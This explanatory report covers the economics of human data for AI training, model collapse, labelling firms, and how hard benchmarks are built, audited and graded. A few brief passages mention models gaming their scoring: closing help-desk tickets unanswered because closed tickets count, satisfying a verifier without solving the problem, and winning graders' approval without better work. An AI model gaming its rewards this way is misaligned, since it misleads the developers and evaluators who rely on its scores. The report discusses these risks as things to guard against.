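At these prices, a rubric costs as much as nine comparisons. Comparisons work better when quality is a matter of taste, as with the tone of a letter. But if the model trains on the same task several times and makes eight attempts each time, paying people to compare all the attempts soon costs more than a rubric.

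A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a help desk with made-up tickets, customer histories and rules for passing on a complaint. The model works through a ticket, and a program or an AI judge scores the outcome. If a $50,000 environment is used for 500 tasks, it adds only $100 to the cost of each. Someone also has to look for shortcuts the model might take, such as closing every ticket unanswered because the program counts closed tickets.

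### What replaced human labels

Developers have found several ways to buy less of this material. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced people's judgements of harmfulness with a model's. A model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised and rewrote its answers using a written list of principles. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices served as preference labels. People still wrote the principles and supplied the labels for helpfulness.

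*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared human and AI labels directly. The researchers trained one version of a model on people's preferences and another on a model's. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the version trained on human labels to a baseline's 73% of the time, and those from the version trained on AI labels 71% of the time. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of the replies from the version trained on AI labels were acceptable, against 76% for the other. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. However, an ordinary reader can judge a short summary, so the result is weak evidence about work where only a specialist would notice a mistake.

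With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answers, so no person has to judge them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason this way, without demonstrations. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek began training its main model, R1, with thousands of readable examples that people had helped to edit.

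Models can also set their own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model write short programs and puzzles about them, such as working out what a program would print. Software ran each program to find the right answer, and the model then tried to solve the puzzle. If s is the share of attempts that succeeded, the reward for setting a puzzle was

1 − s, or 0 if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed

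This pushed the model towards puzzles it could solve only sometimes, from which it learns most. A coding model with 7 billion parameters gained about 15 percentage points on mathematics tests without training on any human-written problems at this stage, although it had learned to program from text that people wrote.

The method requires a program that can determine the right answer, and no such program exists for legal advice. Developers can have a second model filter the first one's answers instead, but the quality of the result is limited by how well the second model filters.

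### How much human data is enough

Several experiments suggest that a small amount of human data provides most of the benefit. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2025) gradually replaced the human-written examples in eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets with synthetic ones. Replacing up to 90% of them had little effect on performance, but replacing the last 10% reduced it sharply. Adding as few as 125 human examples reliably improved a model trained only on synthetic data. Matching the benefit of 200 extra human examples took roughly ten times as many synthetic ones.

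At that ratio, a human example is better value only if it costs less than about ten synthetic ones. For simple tasks, this will rarely be true beyond the first few hundred examples, because a model can write one for a cent or less. The answer could easily be different for contract review, where a synthetic example is worth little until a lawyer has checked it.

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) examined which preference labels are worth buying from people. The researchers collected human and AI labels for the same 10,000 comparisons and trained a program to predict which mixture would produce the best reward model. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures scored 7% to 13% better on a standard test than those trained on human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Sending every comparison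 to a person may therefore cost more and produce a worse reward model.

Sometimes a model can write the demonstrations instead of people. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions from a pool of 59,000, and used reasoning written by Google's Gemini as the demonstrations. Training a capable open model on the 1,000 worked almost as well as training it on all 59,000, probably because the model already knew most of what it needed. A thousand examples can show a model how to use its knowledge, but they could hardly teach it a company's unwritten rules.

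### Does training on model output make models worse?

Many people worry that models will deteriorate as they learn from each other's text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on human-written text, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. Quality fell with each generation, and rare material disappeared first. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each round.

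*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when developers add synthetic data to the old data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, let E be the error after training on real data alone. If each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, the error after n rounds is n × E. If every generation keeps all the earlier data, the error stays below

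E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = E × π²/6

or about 1.64 × E. The newest data makes up a smaller share of the total each time, so its mistakes count for less. After ten rounds the error is ten times as large in the first case and about 1.55 times in the second. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

Some kinds of synthetic data can be harmful even when real data is kept. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy at predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Textbooks written entirely by models were less useful, and mixtures containing them showed some of the decline that the theory predicts.

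So far, model collapse is mostly a danger for developers who discard real data or leave bad model output in their training data. Post-training usually keeps only answers that pass a test or satisfy a judge, and this selection adds information that the model's raw output lacks. Avoiding collapse also creates less work than one might expect, because it requires developers to keep human text, and they already have an enormous amount of it.

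### Is demand holding up?

Mercor's sales suggest that developers are spending more on human data, even if they need little of it. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. In November it raised money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year before.

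About 91% of the first-half revenue, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. A few customers could therefore change revenue quickly. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Some of the earlier growth may also have come from a rival's customers. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Mercor had gained customers who left Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025.

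Mercor's chief executive writes in Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. This is weak evidence, because Foody sells that knowledge and was announcing a funding round. The amount customers pay is better evidence, but it only shows what they need now.

Mercor is preparing for a different kind of work. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on, as Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. Some researchers think such environments could replace part of the human feedback Mercor sells. The purchase may be weaker evidence about the wider market than it seems, because Foody had already invested in Deeptune, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

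Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* offers another argument for future demand. It uses an AI judge to match questions from 29 benchmarks to the 18,797 tasks in a US government list of occupations. A task counts as covered if at least five questions match it. By this measure, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5%, and reach only 208 of 923 occupations. They cover lawyers' tasks well but barely include those of legal secretaries and court clerks. Mercor concludes that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

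The map probably makes the gap look larger than it is. It leaves out benchmarks that the best models have mastered, limits the number per field and omits most private tests. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list understates coverage. Not every gap is a business opportunity, either. Many of the missing tasks are physical, and models may already do others well even though no one has published a test for them. A developer will pay for new material only if it expects that material to improve something customers want.

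Other companies' results are less encouraging, although they have several possible causes. In July 2025 Scale AI cut 200 employees, most of them in its labelling business, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Its interim chief executive said it had hired too many people too quickly, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*. OpenAI and Google had also ended their contracts with Scale because of Meta's stake. Scale's revenue still rose from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025, Forbes reports, as it shifted investment towards building AI applications for large organisations. Even specialised labelling jobs are evidently not secure at every company. In December 2026 Scale cut dozens more jobs, this time from the team that serves leading developers, according to Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data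 Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*.

Surge AI, another large supplier, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, but that figure doesn't show what has happened since. Layoffs at xAI and a Google contractor are clearer evidence about general work. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 data annotators, mostly generalists, and planned to hire many more specialists. The same month, WIRED reported that the Google contractor, GlobalLogic, had dismissed more than 200 people who rated AI answers. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system that could replace them.

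The accounts of Appen, an older labelling company with more than a million contractors, show the change. Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) reports revenue outside China of $127.9 million for 2025, down 21%. That revenue fell another 27% year on year in the first half of 2026. Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) attributes this to a decline in "traditional work", which growth in new areas such as coding, finance and robotics had not yet replaced. In China, where generative AI projects drove growth, revenue rose 80% and lifted the company's total by 17%. Appen also lost a large Google contract in 2024, but that can't explain the further fall in 2026.

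### Is low-paid data work ending?

Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments, argued in a 2025 essay that "sweatshop data" was over. *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (Perrigo, 2025) summarises the reasoning. Early models needed vast numbers of basic labels, which companies bought wherever labour was cheapest. Current models can already recognise a cat and need to learn skills that only specialists have, so well-paid, full-time experts should take over the work. Mechanize has an interest in this conclusion because it competes for the money that developers spend on expert data.

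Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told Perrigo that their numbers were growing. People who used to moderate content and label data were now checking whether AI systems worked as planned. Meta and TikTok still relied on thousands of contractors to remove harmful content. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) also describes a growing global workforce that categorises, tests and moderates material.

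Both sides may be right, because Mechanize mainly describes where new money goes and Miceli describes who is still at work. Spending can move to experts while many low-paid jobs remain, especially if checking models creates new ones. But neither side has a reliable count. Mechanical Turk's closure does not settle the matter, because Amazon gave no specific reason for it (Abdullahi, 2026, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*) and some of the work may have moved elsewhere. The closure does look like part of a wider retreat, since Amazon also stopped accepting new customers for two other human-labelling services in July (The Decoder, *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*).

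### Which labelling work survives

| Work | Direction | Why people still do it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes and tags for common objects, basic sorting of text | Mostly gone as bulk work | They handle rare or unclear cases that models get wrong |
| General ratings and everyday demonstrations | Shrinking | They know what they prefer, and a small human sample keeps AI labels accurate |
| Moderation and routine checks of AI systems | Still widespread, direction uncertain | They are better or cheaper on difficult cases, or the client wants an independent check |
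| Professionals' tasks, ideal answers and rubrics | Growing | They notice errors that models miss and know how their profession works |
| Training environments | Growing | They know how the real workplace operates and can find loopholes in the scoring |
| Data on speech and physical work | Growing from a smaller base | They can supply recordings and actions that existing text does not contain |

Most of the growing work exists because models still make mistakes in professional work, so it could shrink as quickly as general rating did. A model that can find every problem in the Caravel agreement can probably write most of the rubric too. Work on training environments may shrink too, since building one is largely programming.

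Information that a company has never published, such as how much delay Greenleaf will tolerate from a supplier, should keep its value for longer. Mercor is betting on demand for such information. It now builds tests around individual companies' standards, and forecasts that makers of foundation models will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. But recording a company's rules takes little time, so Mercor would need a great many such customers to keep its experts as busy as they are now.

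## Writing questions that advanced models cannot yet answer

Like the lawyers who build training tasks, people who write test questions produce a problem, an answer and a way to score other answers. But current models must often get a test question wrong, and the question loses its value if a developer trains on it. People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of such questions with a scoring method.

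The best models eventually answer nearly every question in a benchmark correctly. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer distinguish those models. This has happened to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the best model scored 39% in late 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists six models from three companies that scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of the set. Diamond has 198 questions, so the best and worst of the six differ by only about seven questions. Finding out which model is better at science requires a harder test.

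### Building a hard test

People commissioning a benchmark first have to decide what they want to learn from its score. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group, argues that a score supports claims only about tasks like those in the test. A high score on GPQA shows that a model can answer self-contained questions in advanced science, but not how much it would help a working biologist. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have predicted that a model scoring 50% on GPQA would affect the economy far more than such models did.

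The next step is to find people to write the questions. For *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and Fields Medal winners, on several hundred original problems (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). GPQA used contractors who had doctorates or were studying for them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions from many academic fields, took contributions from nearly 1,000 experts, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Its organisers, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the labelling company Scale AI, offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

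Payment affects what people write. GPQA paid question writers bonuses when other specialists answered a question correctly and when people from outside the field got it wrong, so the writers had a reason to make questions both clear and hard. Humanity's Last Exam only considered questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly. A writer could meet that requirement with a deep question, a confusing one or one whose listed answer was wrong.

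Question writers have to make lucky guesses unlikely when drafting. GPQA offers four options per question, so a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%. A FrontierMath answer is usually a large number or a complicated mathematical object that a program can check, and reviewers check for problems where a guess would have more than a 1% chance of being right.

The author then tries the draft on current models. This shows whether the question is hard enough, but also reveals it to the companies that run the models. For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried about 20 mathematics research questions on models from Google and OpenAI before choosing ten. They turned off the setting that lets the companies train on conversations, but noted that Google would still keep the data for three days and OpenAI for 30.

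Other experts should now solve the question without seeing the answer. On GPQA, specialists in the same field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question, which suggests that the answers were hard to look up. But this check takes much longer as questions get harder. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. At eight hours each, solving 350 of them again would take 2,800 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Epoch AI's reviewers therefore examined each problem and its solution, and a second group checked a random sample.

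If the experts disagree with the answer key, someone has to find out which is right. The questions, or at least their answers, then have to stay secret. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems. Abouzaid and colleagues published all ten of their questions but encrypted the answers for a week. With this approach, each question works only once.

Finally, the organisers retire the benchmark, or parts of it, when it stops being informative. Burnham doesn't regard early saturation as a failure, because it still shows what models can now do. Burnham recommends publishing a few hard questions first and seeing how models do, to avoid spending six months on a test that is obsolete by the time it is released.

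| | GPQA | FrontierMath | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2023 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Best score at first | 39% | Under 2% | Under 10% |
| Best score in OpenAI's September 2026 list | 96.0% (Diamond) | 97.6% (Tier 4, the hardest set, corrected version) | 65.0% (with tools such as web search) |
| Time to saturation | About two years | Under two years | Not saturated after 20 months |

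Epoch AI added Tier 4 after the first FrontierMath scores, so the rise from 2% understates the progress. Humanity's Last Exam looks like the most durable of the three, partly because many answers in its answer key are wrong.

### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

Throwing out every question that models can answer also raises the proportion of faulty ones. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the filter keeps nearly all the faulty questions while removing most of the sound ones.

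Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions and 5% of the keys are wrong. A model solves 80% of the 950 sound questions, so it fails 190 of them, and it also fails all 50 faulty ones. Of the 240 questions that pass the filter, 50 have wrong keys, or 21%. With a better model that solves 95% of the sound questions, only 47 or 48 sound ones pass, and about half of the surviving questions are faulty. In general, if e is the share of wrong keys and a is the share of sound questions that the model solves, the share of its failures that have wrong keys is

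e / (e + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

The formula assumes that the model's answer never matches a wrong answer key. The formula also applies after a benchmark is finished. As models improve, question writers' mistakes account for a growing share of the models' remaining failures.

Humanity's Last Exam used a filter about as strict as the one in the example. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to beat the models, and about 13,000 succeeded, so the models answered roughly four in five correctly. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, then audited 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions with an agent and human experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

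If a filter removes 80% of sound questions, an initial error rate of just 7.5% would be enough to produce this result, so the question writers need not have been especially careless. But the review was too light to undo the filter's effect. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

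The exam's organisers did their own check of questions in these fields and estimated an error rate of 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. In a later audit, researchers used experts and models to check all 2,500 questions in the exam, and passed 668 without changes. The other 1,832 include questions whose answers the researchers could not confirm, so they are not all necessarily wrong.

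These errors limit how high a model can score. If 18% of the answer keys were wrong throughout the exam, a perfect model would score about 82%. Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 65.0%, would have solved 79% of the questions with correct keys, and wrong keys would account for about half of its failures. A developer that bought more training data to reduce the 35% failure rate would waste part of the money.

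FrontierMath's reviewers were much more careful, but its answer keys turned out to be worse. At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review that about one problem in 20 had errors. An article on systems-analysis.ru describes a second review of 35 problems that found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. That sample is too small to settle the error rate, because with two wrong answers the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%, without counting the missing assumptions.

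In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked them, and the corrected version published in June repaired 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In Tier 4, 19 of 50 problems needed repair or removal. If all 19 had wrong answer keys, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62% on the old version. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which means it missed one of the 41 private problems.

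Some earlier claims about the limits of AI now look doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025 models had collectively solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, and that Epoch judged less than 70% to be within their reach. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably faulty.

Strong models also make wrong answer keys easier to find. In the example with a model that solves 95% of the sound questions, an expert who reads only the model's failures has to check about 98 questions instead of 1,000, and will see all 50 wrong keys. The expert will miss a wrong key if the model makes the same mistake as the question's author, so they should also check some of the questions where the model's answer matched the key.

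### Tests that need fewer question writers

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026), Burnham argues that the usual way of building reasoning benchmarks no longer works. It required text questions that were easy to grade, that an expert could answer within hours, and on which experts beat models. Burnham would drop at least one of these requirements. For instance, Epoch AI staff laid out the pieces of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the manual first used each piece. The best models got about 40% right.

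Another option is to ask questions whose answers nobody knows. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI began in January 2026, consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Those failed attempts are better evidence of difficulty than an author's opinion. Each question asks for something that is hard to find but possible to check, such as a grid of numbers with a particular property, so a program called a verifier can test a model's submission without an answer key.

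Mathematicians still propose the problems and write the verifiers, and three editors judge whether a solution would matter. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page listed five problems removed from the benchmark: two whose verifiers could not reliably recognise a correct solution, two that were not interesting enough, and one whose solution might be too large to check. One of the two that were not interesting enough was the first problem AI had solved, in March. Its author had worked on it since 2019 and planned to publish the solution.

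In August, Epoch AI credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The credit was provisional because three people had worked on the problem with Anthropic's Claude. The same month, a team solved another problem on the list but could not say which ideas had come from people and which from AI. Epoch AI at first counted this as a human solution, then introduced the label "human + AI" for solutions in which AI was essential but did not work alone. Deciding whether a model has passed therefore also takes human judgement.

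The benchmark has no percentage score, partly because some of the problems may be impossible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* guesses that at least 10% of them are, and probably fewer than 40%. The format excludes most of mathematics, because a program can check an example but generally can't check an ordinary written proof that something is always true. Daniel Litt, one of the editors, warns in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that models may find ways to satisfy a verifier without solving the real problem.

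A related benchmark needed even less writing. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on a website of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Google's Formal Conjectures project already included 50 of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and AI translated the other 18. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 with a budget of $300 per problem, while four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five, and the computing for all its attempts cost more than $220,000. This test was much harder for the models of autumn 2026 than FrontierMath, and the only new human contribution to its questions was Bloom's choice of which were worth solving.

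Models may quickly use up the supply of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems on which it had tried an internal model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Once a problem is solved, it can no longer be used to test whether a model can discover something new. Mathematicians can always pose new problems, but these have no history of failed attempts to show that they are hard.

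#### Researchers' own unpublished questions

Abouzaid and colleagues found another source of difficult questions in the many small problems that mathematicians solve on the way to a larger result. For a time the solutions are unpublished, so models could not have learned them from the internet. In February 2026 the team released ten such questions, each of which its members had already solved with a proof of roughly five pages or less. The method adds little writing to a mathematician's work, but a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year.

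The first round gave no official scores. OpenAI thought that at least five of its model's ten proofs were probably correct, after withdrawing its initial judgement that a sixth was too. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Google DeepMind system had solved six, according to a majority of the experts consulted. If these assessments are right, the two systems together solved eight of the ten questions. *Nature* pointed out that nobody outside the companies could confirm that people had not helped.

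The team ran the later rounds itself and paid experts to grade the proofs. In June, the best system solved six or seven of ten new problems, depending on how strictly one treats small gaps (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). In October, the best system solved nine of another ten, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36 in total (First Proof, 2026). Between them, the five systems solved all ten, even though the human solutions now ran to as many as 12 pages.

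With only ten questions in a round, a difference of one or two may be luck, but the trend is clear. The test will saturate unless its organisers move on to longer problems. Grading the answers may take more work than writing the questions. Thirty reviewers met for two days to grade at most 50 proofs, which is an average of more than one working day of reviewer time per proof.

#### Tasks that can grow

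Adamczewski looked for a type of task that people could make harder without inventing new questions. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run any number of times. The original program's behaviour serves as the answer key, so nobody has to write one. The organisers make the task harder by picking a larger program. The smallest have about ten lines of code, and the largest programs ever written have tens of millions.

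Models have moved up this scale faster than Adamczewski expected. By spring 2026 they could do many of the tasks meant to be hard, including rebuilding a program of about 16,000 lines that converts formatted text into web pages, which Adamczewski guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. The best models had not finished the hardest tasks, of about 100,000 lines, after using up to a billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Adamczewski's best guess was that they would succeed with more tokens. The models of autumn 2026 are stronger, so they can probably do more than the spring results show.

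Larger programs can keep the test hard for some time, but each attempt becomes expensive. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, a billion tokens cost between $10,000 and $50,000, before discounts for text the model reads repeatedly. A model may also have memorized the source code of a well-known program during training, which would make the task easier than it looks. Most importantly, larger programs still test only whether a model can build software when the desired result is completely specified, and much of a programmer's job is finding out what the customer wants.

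### When a developer pays for the test

Hard tests are expensive, and AI developers have the money and a reason to pay for them, but they also have a stake in the results. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI received the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

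Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was paying for their work. Epoch AI was free to tell them about the sponsorship, and admits that it should have done so more systematically. However, it had agreed not to name OpenAI publicly without permission, and the announcement of the benchmark in November 2024 did not mention the company. Epoch AI received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

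This arrangement could distort a comparison in several ways. OpenAI could train on the problems, and even if it didn't, it could study their style and buy similar ones. Abouzaid and colleagues note that FrontierMath's short, checkable answers are convenient for reinforcement learning. A sponsor can also influence which abilities people measure by paying for tests in fields where it expects to do well.

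None of this shows that OpenAI's scores are inflated. In its September list, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on Tier 4, and Anthropic did not have the access that OpenAI had, so a model can do very well without it. But we can't tell from that score how much of the ten-point gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra comes from ability.

The 50 withheld solutions allow a partial check on whether OpenAI's model benefited from seeing the answers, because if it did, it should do worse on those problems. Suppose it scores 90% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 80% on the other 50. The margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the ten-point gap could be chance. With only 50 withheld solutions, the comparison would detect a model that had memorised the answers but might miss a modest advantage. It also wouldn't show whether OpenAI had prepared for that style of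 problem, because both sets share the style.

Later projects have reduced the conflict without removing it. Epoch AI owns Open Problems and received support for it from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Any company can buy access to the verifiers, but only OpenAI had done so by September 2026. OpenAI could not have copied the solutions, because nobody knew them, but it could check as many attempts as it liked, which gave it an advantage over developers without access. First Proof accepted donations from both Anthropic and OpenAI for its third round, along with public and charitable money, so it was less dependent on any one sponsor. It gave every system the same 24 hours, hid the systems' names from the graders and promised to publish the full record.

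Anyone relying on a score should ask who owns the questions, which developers have seen them, who ran the test and whether a sponsor could have stopped publication.

### How much of the writing models can take over

Models have written test questions for years. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used a model to produce 154 sets of questions about how models behave, such as whether they repeat a user's political views. Human workers agreed with 90% to 100% of the answers in the key. But these questions tested a model's tendencies rather than its knowledge, and ordinary readers could judge them.

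A model can write a question too hard for itself if the question is easier to set than to answer. For example, a model can hide nine faults in a thousand pages of contracts and keep a list of where they are, and another copy of the model may find only six. MirrorCode uses the same asymmetry, and so do the puzzles in *Absolute Zero*, the method in which a model sets its own training problems. Questions made this way may be difficult for reasons that don't matter, such as oddly worded clauses that no lawyer would write.

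Epoch AI's experience suggests that models are better at building tests than at designing them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code for a benchmark of chess puzzles, but Burnham had to look through the puzzles to notice which features were missing. Asked in spring 2026 how much AI speeds up the work, Adamczewski guessed that it roughly doubles the speed, but said that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham gave a similar answer and said the bottleneck for Open Problems was thinking of problems. Models were not yet good at choosing tasks, although Adamczewski had found newer ones better at suggesting programs for MirrorCode.

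If choosing tasks remains slow, it limits the benefit of automating the rest of the work on a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark takes ten weeks to make, including two weeks to choose the tasks. If software did the other eight weeks' work instantly, each benchmark would still take two weeks, so people could produce at most five times as many.

Burnham estimated that models would be able to build a whole benchmark from a one-line request within six months to three years of the podcast's release in May 2026, so between November 2026 and May 2029, and leaned towards the later end. This is one person's guess, but it suggests that choosing good tasks is a skill like any other, and that models may soon match people at it. Checking answer keys is already partly automated. In FrontierMath, software found the likely errors and people confirmed them.

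Specialists will probably keep writing questions longest in areas where they have information that models lack. A lawyer who knows how Greenleaf, the customer in the contract example, actually treats late breach notices can write a test that no outsider could. That advantage is disappearing in published science and mathematics, where it already makes more sense to collect unsolved problems than to pay experts to write new ones with known answers.

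Deciding what a test is for and which tasks belong in it will probably be the last part of the job to go. A model may become better than Bloom at predicting which problems mathematicians will find interesting, but a hospital still has to decide which mistakes it will tolerate before it can test a medical model. Someone independent of the developer also has to own the questions, at least while companies profit from high scores. Neither role needs many people. One mathematician chose the 68 Erdős problems, and three editors were enough for Open Problems.

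## Grading answers with people, rubrics and AI judges

Someone has to judge how good a model's answer is, or build a system that can. Grading is easiest when the grader could have done the task, as a lawyer could have written the Caravel memo. Even then, competent graders often disagree, and models can learn to win their approval without doing better work.

### Choosing between a program, an AI judge and a person

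| Method | Use it when | In the contract example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks | A correct answer has a predictable form | It confirms that every clause quoted in the memo is in the contract | It can reject a good answer in an unexpected form |
| An AI judge grades | Experts can list what a good answer contains, and there are too many answers for people to read | It decides whether the memo reports the conflict over notice periods | It can overlook faults that the criteria don't mention |
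| A person grades | Quality depends on the work as a whole, or nobody has tested an AI judge on this kind of work | A partner decides whether the memo could go to Greenleaf | It is slow and expensive, and graders disagree |

The methods work well together in sequence, with each step leaving less work for the next, more expensive one. A program can reject memos that misquote the contract, an AI judge can apply the 46 criteria to the rest, and a partner can read a sample of those that pass.

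Human grading was never practical for benchmarks with thousands of short questions. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski notes that it makes more sense now that some tests consist of one large piece of work. Producing that work can take tens of thousands of dollars of computing, so paying an expert $2,000 to examine it for two days adds little to the total cost.

### Running a human grading exercise

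Suppose a law firm has 200 memos from two models and wants to know which model to buy. It first has to hide which model wrote each memo, because graders may favour a name they trust. Removing the names may not be enough, because the style could still reveal the source. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which experts compared unlabelled work from several models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself. The firm can put all the memos into one template and ask the graders afterwards to guess which model wrote each one. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding worked.

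The graders then need practice. Two lawyers mark the same 20 memos, including several borderline ones, and compare their marks with a partner's. This shows where the instructions are vague. For example, should a memo pass if it finds the ten-day clause but recommends accepting it? The firm should answer such questions before the real grading starts, and leave the practice memos out of the results.

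Next, both lawyers grade all 200 memos without seeing each other's marks. Each should get the memos in a different random order, because a mediocre memo looks better after three bad ones. They discuss the memos they disagree on only after both have finished grading, and a third lawyer decides any they can't settle.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, marks proofs in much the same way. Burnham explains on the podcast that two judges mark each proof against a detailed rubric, argue over disputed marks, and extend the rubric when a student tries something it doesn't cover. Graders who change a rubric halfway through have to re-mark any earlier answers the change affects. In 2025 Google submitted its AI system's proofs anonymously, so the judges marked them like any student's. The proofs reached the gold-medal standard.

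Finally, the firm should report how often the lawyers agreed before they discussed anything. Suppose each of them passed 160 of the 200 memos, and they gave the same verdict on 170, or 85%. That sounds high, but two lawyers who passed 80% of the memos at random would often agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both lawyers would pass a memo 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

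Both lawyers failed the same 25 memos, and just one lawyer failed each of another 30, so they agreed on fewer than half of the 55 memos that at least one of them failed.

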